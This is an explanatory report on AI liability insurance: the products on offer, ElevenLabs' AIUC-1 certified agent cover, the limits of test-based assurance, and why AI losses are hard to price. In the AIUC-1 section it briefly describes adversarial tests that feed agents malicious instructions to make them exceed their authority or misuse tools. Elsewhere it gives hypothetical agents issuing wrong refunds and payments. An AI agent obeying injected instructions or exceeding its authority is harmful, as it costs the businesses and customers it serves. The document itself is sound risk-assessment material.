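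Testudo said it turns AI vendors away because technology E&O insurance already covers them. But Reinsurance News, reporting on Armilla's original policy in 2025, wrote that technology E&O policies typically exclude or underinsure AI failures, especially when a business adapts or trains a model itself. Each account suits the product it accompanies, since Armilla accepts vendors. Whether a particular vendor is covered depends on its policy. A vendor whose E&O policy doesn't mention AI has a reasonable case for cover, but one whose policy has Berkley's exclusion should not assume it is covered.

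### HSB's cover for small businesses

HSB, an insurer in the Munich Re group, announced an AI liability product for small and mid-sized businesses in March 2026. HSB offers it through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies once regulators approve. HSB says it covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that result from the business's use of AI. In one of its examples, an appliance shop's employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and a mistake in them floods a customer's home.

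CG 40 47 removes these same three kinds of harm from a CGL policy, and the match is deliberate. Timothy Zeilman, HSB's head of product ownership, said in *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs* that HSB would ideally work with insurers that adopt the exclusions and then want to "write back" cover for their customers.

The AI cover a business buys back may be much smaller than the cover it lost. *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* (Jones) reports that the product pays for defense, settlements and judgments, and that partner insurers can approve limits of up to $100,000 on their own authority. Suppose a shop has a $1 million CGL policy, its insurer adds CG 40 47, and the shop buys back $100,000 of AI cover. If the flooded home leads to a $250,000 claim, the shop collects at most $100,000, whereas its CGL policy would normally have covered the whole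 claim before the exclusion.

HSB's product also leaves out purely financial loss, such as a claim over a price that the shop's chatbot misquoted.

### AI wording in ordinary policies

Buying a separate AI policy makes most sense if the business's other policies cover AI poorly. CFC has instead added AI wording to policies its customers already buy. CFC (2026) announced the change on June 25 for seven products: technology E&O, professional liability, digital health, intellectual property, management liability, media, and its "proactive response" cyber policy. The wording addresses hallucination, AI-generated content and model drift. In a later announcement, CFC (2026) gave July 30 as the date for its media policy.

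CFC's chief underwriting officer, Nick Line, called AI "an accelerant of existing risk", which explains the design of CFC's AI wording. A consultant with CFC's professional liability policy is still covered only if a client claims that careless work caused a loss. The AI wording should stop CFC from arguing that the policy doesn't apply because a model made the error, but it does not extend the policy to the consultant's own lost files.

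For many businesses this is the simplest arrangement, since one insurer handles the claim whether a person or an agent made the mistake. Its value depends on details that CFC's announcements leave out, including whether AI losses have a sublimit. AI claims may also share a limit with the consultant's other claims, while a separate AI policy would have its own limit.

AXA XL took a narrower approach in October 2024 by adding an optional endorsement to its cyber policy. AXA XL (2024) lists three risks: data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model; carelessly failing to get permission to use copyrighted or licensed material; and liability under the European Union's AI Act. CSIS describes the endorsement as limited to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* reports that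 it does not cover risks from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

The endorsement is useful to a company that trains a model, but it doesn't address most agent errors. A retailer whose agent sends out wrong refunds has suffered no data poisoning and probably broken no AI law. CSIS argues that restricting the endorsement to a company's own models leaves out the customers most likely to need cover. It suggests the restriction exists because an underwriter can examine the training data and testing of a model the customer controls, while a customer using somebody else's model can't show the insurer how it was made.

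AXA XL and Testudo therefore chose nearly opposite customers. Many companies run agents by renting a model and giving it access to their systems, and Testudo's policy suits them better. AXA XL belongs to the AXA group, which was also among the most active filers of AI exclusions in the United States. An insurer can generally exclude AI losses and still sell cover for the few it feels able to assess.

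### Harbor and other newcomers

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, announced itself in October 2026 with $10 million in funding and a product that combines insurance with monitoring. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), its software lists every AI agent a company runs and measures the risk of each. It checks the agents' decisions against the company's rules, blocks any that break them, and reassesses an agent's risk whenever its model, tools or data change. Harbor then insures the risk that remains.

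Monitoring each decision could prevent some losses that a yearly application would miss. If a retailer bars refunds above $500 without approval, the software could stop an agent from paying $5,000. Plausible but false answers would be harder to catch, because a company seldom has a written rule for every fact its agent might get wrong.

Harbor's insurance is harder to assess than its software because Insurance Journal's report names no insurer, limit, premium or exclusion. A company with $10 million in funding could not safely back many million-dollar policies by itself, so another insurer probably bears most of the risk.

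PYMNTS, citing The Information, lists Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among other startups with standalone AI liability policies. CSIS reports that the state-controlled insurer PICC has tested generative AI cover in China for infringement of intellectual property, portrait and reputation rights. AIUC sells cover of up to $50 million with its own testing standard.

### How the products compare

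"Not public" in the table marks details that the companies' announcements and the reports on them do not give.

| Product | Who carries the risk | What makes it pay | Highest known limit | Main exclusions | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Munich Re companies | The model misses an agreed target (some versions: a liability claim) | 15 million euros or dollars through Mosaic; otherwise negotiable | Not public | AI vendors and businesses that run AI |
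| Armilla | Lloyd's syndicates, including Chaucer and Axis | A third-party claim or an investigation over an AI error | $25 million | Not public | AI vendors and companies that use AI |
| Vanguard AI | Chaucer for cyber and technology; Armilla's backers for AI | A cyber incident, a technology claim or an AI liability claim | $10 million cyber, plus $25 million or more for AI | Not public | Companies that want both covers |
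| Testudo | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | A third-party claim over generative AI output | $9.25 million | Sellers of AI products, standard cyberattacks, intentional misuse | US users of generative AI with revenue up to $10 billion |
| HSB | Not public | A lawsuit over injury, property damage or advertising injury | $100,000 on the partner insurer's authority | Not public; pure financial loss is outside the cover | Small and mid-sized customers of partner insurers |
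| CFC's AI wording | Not public | The ordinary trigger of each policy | Not public | Not public | Buyers of seven CFC policies |
| AXA XL's endorsement | AXA XL companies | Data poisoning, usage-rights or EU AI Act liability | Not public | Outside services such as ChatGPT | Companies with their own generative models |
| Harbor | Not public | An agent fails or causes a loss | Not public | Not public | Banks, insurers and other regulated companies |

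A small company may qualify for much less than Armilla's highest limit of $25 million, or may not want to pay for that much cover. Several limits also include legal costs or apply to all of a year's claims combined, so a business with two bad incidents could exhaust its cover on the first.

Little is known about prices. PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. These ranges don't match premiums to limits, so they can't be used to calculate a price per million dollars of cover. Founder Shield says the price of Testudo's policy depends on what the AI does, whether customers deal with it directly, and the company's revenue and industry. The quality and stability of the model determine the premium for aiSure.

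#### Losses that only the business suffers

Most of these products pay only if someone else makes a claim, but many agent mistakes hurt only the company that deployed the agent. If a retailer's agent sends $80,000 to the wrong supplier, Testudo's and HSB's policies would not cover the loss, and nothing on Armilla's list clearly covers it either. The same is true if an agent deletes its company's internal records, unless the deletion also harms a client.

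The own-losses version of aiSure could pay without a claim from a third party, but one wrong payment would seldom push an agent's error rate past the agreed limit. Harbor's description, "if the agent fails or causes a loss", is broad enough to include the $80,000, though only the policy wording could confirm it. A business that replaces a cyber policy covering unintended outages with an AI liability policy could end up less protected against its own agent.

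### Policies sold and claims paid

Insurers have sold some of these policies, but there are no public totals. Munich Re names several aiSure customers, including TWAICE and Sustaind. It says Sustaind uses AI to track legal requirements in more than 120 countries and has backing from Great Lakes Insurance, a Munich Re company. Armilla describes the kinds of companies it serves and says it has carried out more than 500 AI evaluations, but it gives no count of policies.

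A Geneva Association survey of 600 businesses, cited by American Banker, suggests strong demand. More than 90 percent said they would value insurance for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Fewer may actually buy it, because the survey didn't commit them to a purchase and some may assume that their present policies already cover AI.

There is even less evidence of claims paid. Founder Shield's five "claim examples" for Testudo's policy are hypothetical, and so are HSB's examples. Munich Re has sold aiSure for eight years, but there are no published totals of payments under it. A performance policy should produce payments sooner than a liability policy, because the insurer can pay once the performance figures are available, without waiting for a lawsuit. Customers may prefer to keep such payments private, since each one shows that a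 model performed worse than promised.

Lewin-Smith, who sells dedicated AI policies, told Ross that traditional underwriters were paying AI claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand", but he gave no figures. Reuters reported in Claims Journal in August that there was relatively little historical claims data on AI-driven losses.

HSB's Zeilman told Snape that insurers can begin to estimate how large some AI losses might be, but that their frequency remains highly uncertain. He expects most early claims to involve intellectual property and reputation, with physical injury claims developing more slowly. If he is right, the first payments under HSB's policy are more likely to be for problems such as a copied picture in an advertisement than for damage such as a flooded kitchen.

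## ElevenLabs, AIUC-1 and insurance based on testing

On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs announced insurance for the AI voice agents that businesses build on its platform. The cover depends on a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC wrote for testing AI agents. Armilla and Munich Re also assess a buyer's AI before they sell cover, but AIUC publishes the list of things it checks. Much less is public about the insurance policy.

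### What ElevenLabs announced

More than three million voice agents run on ElevenLabs' ElevenAgents platform, where they answer support calls, make sales and book appointments. The company said that businesses could now insure these agents and their actions "just like any other employee". It gave the example of a loss caused by an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

AIUC, which made the insurance possible, is a San Francisco startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its founders are Rune Kvist, Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani, and its investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Kvist, the chief executive, used to work at Anthropic. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

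Reports disagree about who holds the policy. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says ElevenLabs obtained it, while FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* describes a product that lets enterprises insure the agents they run on the platform. AIUC's usual business suggests the first version is right. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC planned at launch to cover AI companies so that they could protect their enterprise customers. But ElevenLabs also invites customers to certify their own agents, and those customers may be able to buy their own policies.

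Whether a customer gets much protection could depend on whose name the policy is in. For example, a hotel chain might pay ElevenLabs $20,000 a year and face $300,000 in claims from callers after its voice agent misquotes prices. A policy in the hotel chain's name could pay those claims. A liability policy in ElevenLabs' name would normally pay only what ElevenLabs owes, which the 12-month cap in its standard terms outside Europe would limit to $20,000. The hotel chain would bear the other $280,000. Insurance in ElevenLabs' name would therefore help customers much more if the company had also promised them more than its standard terms do, but it has not announced such a promise.

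TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that traditional insurers carry the risk. It lists three covered losses: financial loss from hallucinations, data leakage and unauthorized advice. Buyers choose the three to five risks that concern them most, so another AIUC customer may have different cover. The summary misnames AIUC's lead investor, Nat Friedman, as "Freeman", so other details may also be wrong.

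AIUC has advertised limits of up to $50 million since its launch. Why You Should Join, a newsletter about startups, lists hallucinations, data leakage, intellectual property claims and failed tool actions among the losses AIUC's program covers. These descriptions of the program don't establish the limit or full cover of the ElevenLabs policy. ElevenLabs' announcement refers to "leading insurers" without naming any, and gives no limit, retention, premium or exclusions.

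#### Whether it was the first

ElevenLabs called the insurance "first-of-its-kind" and said it was the first company to go live with a policy backed by AIUC-1. The second claim is probably true. TBPN Digest's title wrongly calls the policy the world's first AI insurance policy, since Munich Re's aiSure dates from 2018 and Armilla's liability policy from 2025. Armilla AI (2026) also announced enhanced cover for autonomous agents on January 21, three weeks before ElevenLabs' announcement.

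The newer part is that the insurance is linked to a published standard. A company considering a certified agent can read the requirements, which it can't do with an insurer's private assessment.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC may update the standard every quarter. In July 2026, AIUC filed its *Response to Consultation* with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The filing comes with the text of the standard's July 15 release, which has 51 active requirements in six groups that AIUC calls pillars.

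| Pillar | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have a third party test resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs such as high-risk advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for false answers that cost customers money |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the AI for cyberattacks |

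ElevenLabs' guide to the standard gives the same total. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* adds that there are 130 controls under the requirements, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does.

A requirement states an aim, and its controls are ways of meeting it. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. To show that it restricts unsafe tool calls, the vendor could produce records of the agent's past tool calls, the limits on its transactions, and the settings that list its approved tools. Under a separate requirement, an outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

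Human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplemental control in this example. According to AIUC, the requirements for sending high-risk outputs to a human reviewer and for human intervention while the agent is working are also optional. An agent could therefore earn the certificate even if nobody approves its refunds. This makes sense for a standard that has to fit many kinds of agent, but an insurer covering large payments may want more human oversight.

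The four reliability requirements, which cover hallucinations and tool calls, are the most relevant to misquoted prices and wrong refunds. Many of the fifteen accountability requirements call for documents, such as a written failure plan or a record of where the company processes data. These documents may help limit a loss after something goes wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often the agent errs.

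#### From gap assessment to renewal

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks and has four stages, according to Limebear. The first is a gap assessment, which establishes what the agents do and which safeguards are missing. The second is fixing the gaps. AIUC's own team carries out the assessment and helps with the fixes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

In the third stage, AIUC runs adversarial tests on the working system, trying to make the agent fail. It might feed the agent a malicious instruction, press it to invent a fact, or try to get it to use a tool it shouldn't. AIUC bases the scenarios on documented AI failures and chooses tests to suit the agent, such as voice-specific tests for a voice agent.

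An outside auditor then examines the evidence. Schellman, the first accredited audit firm, collects the evidence and writes the report. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC and Schellman say that AIUC issues it.

The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year. If AIUC has updated the standard in the meantime, it may test the agent against the new threats too.

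ElevenLabs' customers can get certified faster because agents built on its platform start with up to 75 percent of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its voice agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. This makes certification practical for a business without a large technical team, but more of the evidence may concern safeguards that ElevenLabs controls than what the customer has added.

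### From a test result to a premium

AIUC said at its launch that audit results would affect the cost and availability of its insurance, according to Reinsurance News. AIUC has not published a formula for this. The AIUC-led study of the agent economy recommends that insurers use performance scores as "quasi-actuarial data", a partial substitute for the claims history they lack. Trout and colleagues also suggest adjusting the price to reflect the system's specifications and safeguards.

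In a simple version, the insurer would multiply four numbers: the calls an agent handles in a year, the share that go wrong, the share of failures that lead to a paid claim, and the average payment. An agent that handles a million calls a year and fails in 0.05 percent of them would have 500 failures. If one failure in ten leads to a paid claim and the average payment is $2,000, the insurer can expect 50 claims costing $100,000. It would then add its expenses, a profit margin and an allowance for uncertainty. If better safeguards halved the failure rate, the expected cost would fall to $50,000.

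Tests can help only with the second number. The first comes from a company's call records, but the insurer needs claims experience to estimate the other two. A hallucinated opening time and a hallucinated medical instruction might each count as one failed test, though the medical instruction could cost thousands of times more.

Other startups are trying similar methods. Klaimee, a rival to AIUC, turns the results of more than 100 behavior tests into a risk score and an insurance price, according to its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator.

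An insurer can also use certification without quantifying the risk. It might refuse to quote for an uncertified agent, or require the customer to keep the certificate valid throughout the policy period. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers could encourage insurers to make certain standards a minimum requirement for cover. They also discuss lapsed certification as a ground for refusing a claim.

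If a policy requires an AI agent to be certified, the buyer should settle before signing which date counts, and whether a lapse matters if it had nothing to do with the loss. For example, if a company's certificate expires on August 31, its agent gives bad advice on September 10, and the company renews the certificate before the client claims in November, the insurer might refuse to pay because the agent was uncertified when it made the mistake. The company would answer that the agent was certified when the claim arrived. ElevenLabs has not disclosed whether its policy has this requirement.

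For some risks, a specific condition would be more useful than a certificate. An insurer worried about refunds could require a person to approve any payment above $500, which limits the damage from an error, whatever caused it.

### What 5,835 tests can prove

ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment", but does not say how many they passed. Limebear says that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, so the figures should exist.

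Even if the agents passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were independent of one another and resembled real calls, an agent that fails very rarely could still have passed them all by luck. Statisticians commonly give a 95 percent upper bound, which here is the failure rate at which a perfect result would occur only one time in 20. If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)^5,835. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/5,835, or 0.05 percent.

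A failure rate of 0.05 percent would produce about 500 failures in a million calls. The true rate could be much lower, but this number of tests can't rule out a rate of 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The upper bound on the failure rate is higher for any single kind of failure. If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly over 14 categories, each category would have about 417. Passing all 417 would give an upper bound of about 0.7 percent, or about 7,000 failures in a million calls. If only one category concerned data leaks, an insurer that covered only leaks would have to start from that figure.

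Tests provide even weaker evidence about rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million calls, AIUC would need about three million tests without a failure, more than 500 times as many as ElevenLabs reported. An insurer worried that an agent might read out a whole customer database would do better to check whether the agent has access to that database.

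#### Adversarial tests and ordinary calls

Real calls differ from AIUC's tests, so even the 0.05 percent figure is hard to use. Testers look for weak points, while most callers make routine requests such as changing a booking, so an agent that fails 5 percent of adversarial tests may fail far less often in daily use. But the tests can also miss ordinary problems such as a bad line, an unfamiliar accent or an outdated price list, so the failure rate could be higher in use than in the tests.

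Many adversarial tests may also be variations on the same attack. If the 5,835 tests consisted of 200 attacks with about 29 versions of each, and an agent that resisted one version nearly always resisted the rest, they would provide little more information than 200 independent tests. Passing all 200 would give an upper bound of 1.5 percent. ElevenLabs has not disclosed how similar its tests were.

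Real attackers don't choose their methods at random either. Someone who finds one instruction that works can use it on thousands of calls and share it with others, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

The tests can still expose a serious weakness before an agent goes into service and show the vendor what to fix. Repeating them each quarter can reveal whether an update has made the agent worse. Even if an insurer can't convert the results into a reliable failure rate, it can use them to turn down bad risks or demand repairs.

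#### What the customer changes

Businesses can build very different agents on the same platform. A dental practice might let its agent read an appointment calendar, while a bank might let its agent move money. Each business writes its own instructions and connects its own data. Tests on ElevenLabs' agents would not reveal a mistake in those instructions or data, even though the mistake could cause a loss.

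AIUC accepts this point. It told the Financial Stability Board that an AI provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It wants the assessment to cover the agent's instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and human approvals as well as the underlying model. By AIUC's reasoning, ElevenLabs' certificate is only a starting point for judging a customer's agent. Immobiliare.it's decision to certify its own agent fits that advice better than relying on ElevenLabs' certificate would.

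The agent can also change after the tests. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and a different group of customers. Quarterly tests alone would catch some of these late. If a retailer's agent passes on March 1 and gets a refund tool on March 15, the tool could be in use for eleven weeks before the next test on June 1. An insurer could avoid that gap by requiring the retailer to report such changes and test them before use.

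The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows the audit covers. A vendor could certify a simple support agent and display the badge beside a more powerful product. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

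### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified companies become eligible for. Zeltser reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns money from both certificates and insurance has a reason to let more customers pass. AIUC also helps vendors fix their gaps and then tests the results, so a failure might reflect badly on its own advice.

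The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, a widely used audit of how service companies protect data, where auditors compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the audit's credibility. For AIUC-1, such competition mainly affects the review of documents and evidence, because AIUC runs the adversarial tests whichever auditor the vendor picks. However, while the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has authority over SOC 2, AIUC-1's auditors answer to AIUC, which has a commercial interest in certification.

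The closest precedent Zeltser cites is the credit-rating business, in which companies pay the agencies that rate their debt. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them an incentive the rating agencies lacked, because AIUC bears the resulting losses directly if it certifies unsafe agents.

Other insurers pay the claims, which weakens the argument. If AIUC itself had to pay $5 million after a careless test, it would have good reason to test more carefully. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says AIUC's financial stake consists of commission and contingent commission on policies that an insurer carries. Ordinary commission is a share of the premium, while contingent commission is an extra payment that usually depends on how profitable the policies are. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it is not neutral,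 but its account fits Kvist's statement that traditional insurers hold the risk.

Some invented figures illustrate how much this weakens the incentive. Suppose AIUC arranges policies with $10 million in premiums and earns 15 percent in ordinary commission, plus another 5 percent if claims stay low. If lax testing leads to $8 million in extra claims, the insurers pay that amount, while AIUC loses its $500,000 contingent commission but keeps the other $1.5 million and any certification fees.

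AIUC could also lose future business. If claims are high, its insurers can raise their prices or stop working with it, and because AIUC doesn't carry the risk itself, it can't operate for long without an insurer. This gives AIUC a reason to test properly, but the penalty may come late, since liability claims can take years. Kvist also expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data, so early losses may not lead to stricter tests.

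The insurers have the strongest reason to make sure the tests are sound, because they pay if the tests miss something. They could ask for the raw results, repeat some of the tests, or require AIUC to pay part of each claim. Insurers took a more direct approach in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the hazards of electricity. It is not public whether AIUC's insurers check its work in any of these ways, and buyers can hardly ask them while ElevenLabs and AIUC keep the insurers' names private.

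AIUC acknowledged part of the problem in its filing, where it disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance. It said that companies should be free to use other frameworks, provided that the assessor's conflicts of interest, methods and findings are transparent. It also warned that relying on a few assessors or test methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". ElevenLabs could come closer to that standard of transparency by publishing its pass rates for the 14 categories.

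## Why insurers find AI losses hard to price

Tests like AIUC's can help an insurer estimate how often an AI agent fails, but not how many failures will become claims or what each claim will cost. Insurers can take these numbers from decades of claims for fires or car accidents, but they have to guess most of them for AI agents. A modest change in one guess can make the price several times higher.

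### A premium for a customer-service agent

An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is what it would pay on average if the same year could happen many times over:

expected loss = claim frequency × average claim size

premium = expected loss + expenses + margin for uncertainty + cost of capital

Expenses include the broker's commission and the insurer's staff costs. The margin allows for the chance that the estimate is too low. The cost of capital is the return investors want for supplying the money an insurer has to keep available for a year much worse than average.

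Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 200,000 conversations a year and makes a serious error, such as misstating a warranty, in one of every 10,000. That is 20 errors a year. If one in five leads to a paid claim, and the insurer pays $10,000 per claim after the retention, it can expect four claims a year, costing $40,000 in total. The table adds invented but plausible figures for the other costs and shows the same calculation for an agent that errs ten times as often.

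| | One error in 10,000 | One error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors a year | 20 | 200 |
| Paid claims a year | 4 | 40 |
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty (25% of expected loss) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of capital (10% of $200,000 or $600,000) | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Expenses (30% of premium) | $30,000 | $240,000 |
| Premium | $100,000 | $800,000 |

Hardly any retailer would pay $800,000 for a policy with a limit of $1 million a year. Yet anyone who tried out the two agents would find them much alike, because one avoids serious errors 99.99 percent of the time and the other 99.9 percent. An insurer that charged $100,000 to cover the worse agent could expect to lose $330,000 on it in a year.

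### Few claims to learn from

An insurer could work out the right premium if it had enough past claims. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, traditionally want 1,082 claims before they rely on an insurer's claim count alone. With that many, there is a 90 percent chance that the observed frequency is within 5 percent of the true one. If each retailer had four claims a year, the insurer would need a year of data from about 270 similar retailers. If each customer instead had one large claim every 50 years, it would need about 54,000 customers. Actuaries can work with fewer claims by blending them with figures for a similar, older risk, but they then have to decide which older risk is similar enough to an AI agent.

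Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) reports that there is no historical data on AI failures and claims. Coalition's cyber data includes chatbot claims, but according to Andrews, these relied on a 1969 Florida law about intercepted communications, so they are little help in pricing losses from wrong answers.

#### What the lawsuit counts contain

Some insurers use lawsuit counts in place of claims data. The most quoted figure, a 978 percent rise in US generative AI lawsuits from 2021 to 2025, comes from Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced the paper with MIT and Testudo, which sells insurance against such suits.

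The percentage sounds less dramatic given the small number of suits. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports just over 700 suits from 2020 to 2025, with filings up 59 percent in 2024 and 137 percent in 2025. It gives no yearly counts, but these figures together imply roughly 30 to 35 suits in 2021 and 330 to 380 in 2025. Another summary of the paper, *Gallagher Re*, measures the same rise from 2020, which would hardly change these estimates.

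More businesses were also using the technology. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a study for the Geneva Association by Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), cites McKinsey surveys that put the share of organizations using generative AI at 33 percent in 2023 and 71 percent in 2025. Suits nearly quadrupled over the same two years, so suits per user grew by about 75 percent. The comparison is rough because the surveys were global and the lawsuits American, but an insurer needs a rate per customer, which the 978 percent figure doesn't provide.

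Other counts are far lower. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) cites a count of 168 federal cases, with seven in 2022 and 94 in 2025. By October 2025, Armilla had found only 189 matters since 2012, even though its database includes state courts, regulators' actions and older kinds of AI. The counts evidently use different definitions of an AI lawsuit.

Nobody has published how many of the 700 suits concern mistakes by businesses using AI. Risk & Insurance gives 11.9 percent for patents, 11.2 percent (about 78 suits) for copyright and 10.2 percent for privacy and misuse of personal data, which leaves two-thirds uncategorized. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* counts over 70 infringement suits against AI companies, so most of the 78 copyright suits were probably against developers. In the federal count, OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of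 the 168 cases.

The closest available figure for errors comes from Armilla, which found that about 5 percent of the cases it examined, or around ten out of 200, concerned hallucinations or misrepresentation. If the same share applied to Gallagher Re's total for 2025, the United States would have had about 20 such suits that year. That number may be rising. The law firm Jones Walker wrote in August 2026 that copyright was still the largest category but that newer suits increasingly targeted businesses that deploy AI.

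With so few cases, the trends are unstable. In June 2025 Testudo reported that filings for January to March were up 23 percent on the year before, but up 81 percent once April was included, according to Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025). At that time, Testudo listed breach of contract, invasion of privacy and misrepresentation as the top legal grounds. By January 2026 the top grounds were patent and copyright infringement, according to Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025*. An insurer that had based its prices on the June ranking would have been charging the wrong customers more.

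Lawsuits also leave out most small disputes. A customer who loses $600 because of a chatbot will usually complain, accept a voucher or give up.

### Models that change during the policy year

Even a good record of claims may describe an agent that no longer exists, because an AI vendor may replace the underlying model several times in one policy year. Armilla points out that courts rule on harm from models deployed years earlier. An agent's record from three years ago concerns a different product, so it is less useful to an insurer than a driver's record of the same age.

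Suppose the retailer's vendor updates its model at the end of April, and the new version misreads warranty terms, so that serious errors rise from one in 10,000 conversations to one in 2,000. If conversations are spread evenly over the year, the retailer will have about 73 serious errors instead of 20. The expected loss will be about $147,000 instead of $40,000, but the insurer has already fixed the premium. Updates more often improve a model, and the retailer then pays too much until renewal.

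Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the Geneva Association study, sees two further problems. Changes to a system make it hard to choose when to assess it. A general-purpose model can also respond to such a wide range of questions that an underwriter can't anticipate every incident, even if the customer uses the model for one narrow task.

### Losses from hundreds of dollars to over a billion

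Moffatt's damages against Air Canada came to C$650.88. The online legal service DoNotPay paid a civil penalty of $193,000 in a case about deceptive AI claims. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay more than $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books used to train Claude, according to The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025). These cases have little in common beyond AI. An insurer that averages them together will badly overcharge a business that merely uses a chatbot, because that business doesn't face a developer's liability for training data.

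Testudo reported a median of about $4 million for settled AI lawsuits in its June 2025 announcement. That figure overstates the loss from most agent errors because people rarely sue over small sums and companies often keep small settlements private.

A wide range of claim sizes also makes the average depend on rare events. Suppose an insurer's customers will make 100 claims, of which 99 are for $1,000 and one is for $10 million. The average claim is about $101,000. An insurer that has so far seen only the small claims will estimate the average at $1,000 and charge about a hundredth of what it needs.

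Policy limits reduce this problem. With a limit of $1 million per claim, the average payment in the example falls to about $11,000. The insurer's early estimate would then be too low by a factor of 11 instead of 100. This is one reason a new insurer can offer a small limit long before it can sensibly offer a large one.

### What the insurer can't see

The retailer knows whether its agent can issue refunds, how often staff correct it and whether anybody reads the complaints, but the insurer knows only what the retailer chose to write on the application. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it causes two problems.

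Adverse selection means the customers most likely to have losses are also the most likely to buy insurance. Suppose half of an insurer's potential customers are careful, with an expected loss of $20,000 each, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $60,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to base its price on the average, $40,000. Careful customers find this expensive and drop out, the average rises toward $60,000, and the insurer has to raise its price.

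In the Geneva Association survey, businesses that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for insurance. Frequent minor failures did not necessarily have the same effect. Jia and colleagues read these results as a sign of possible adverse selection. They may be right, but a business that has had one bad failure might also have fixed the cause, which would make it less risky to insure than it looks.

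Moral hazard means people take less care once somebody else will pay for the loss. A retailer that employs two people to check its agent's promises might cut those jobs after buying insurance. A retention discourages this, because the retailer still pays the first part of every loss. Jia and colleagues also suggest making audits, outside certification, incident reports or restrictions on use a condition of the policy. *Insights*, a shorter article by Eling, Jia and Wang, adds documented governance practices to this list.

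AI developers can also withhold information. In June 2026 Gallagher Re published a report on models that developers release only to selected partners, with Anthropic's Mythos as the main example. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, said that a model nobody can independently evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced", according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. He expects insurers that lack access to charge for their uncertainty. If the retailer's insurer raised its margin from $10,000 to $40,000 for this reason, the premium for the same agent would rise from $100,000 to about $143,000.

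Pocock's conclusion is too strong for most businesses. Car insurers price drivers from their records without understanding how they think, and an insurer could price a support agent from its record in service. Few retailers are likely to run such an agent on a restricted model anyway. Gallagher Re's criticism of current model evaluations applies to many more policies. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports the firm's view that these evaluations were not originally designed for underwriting and tend to measure performance on tests instead of behavior in real use. Gallagher Re also wants evaluators to retest models as developers update them.

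### The Geneva Association's nine criteria

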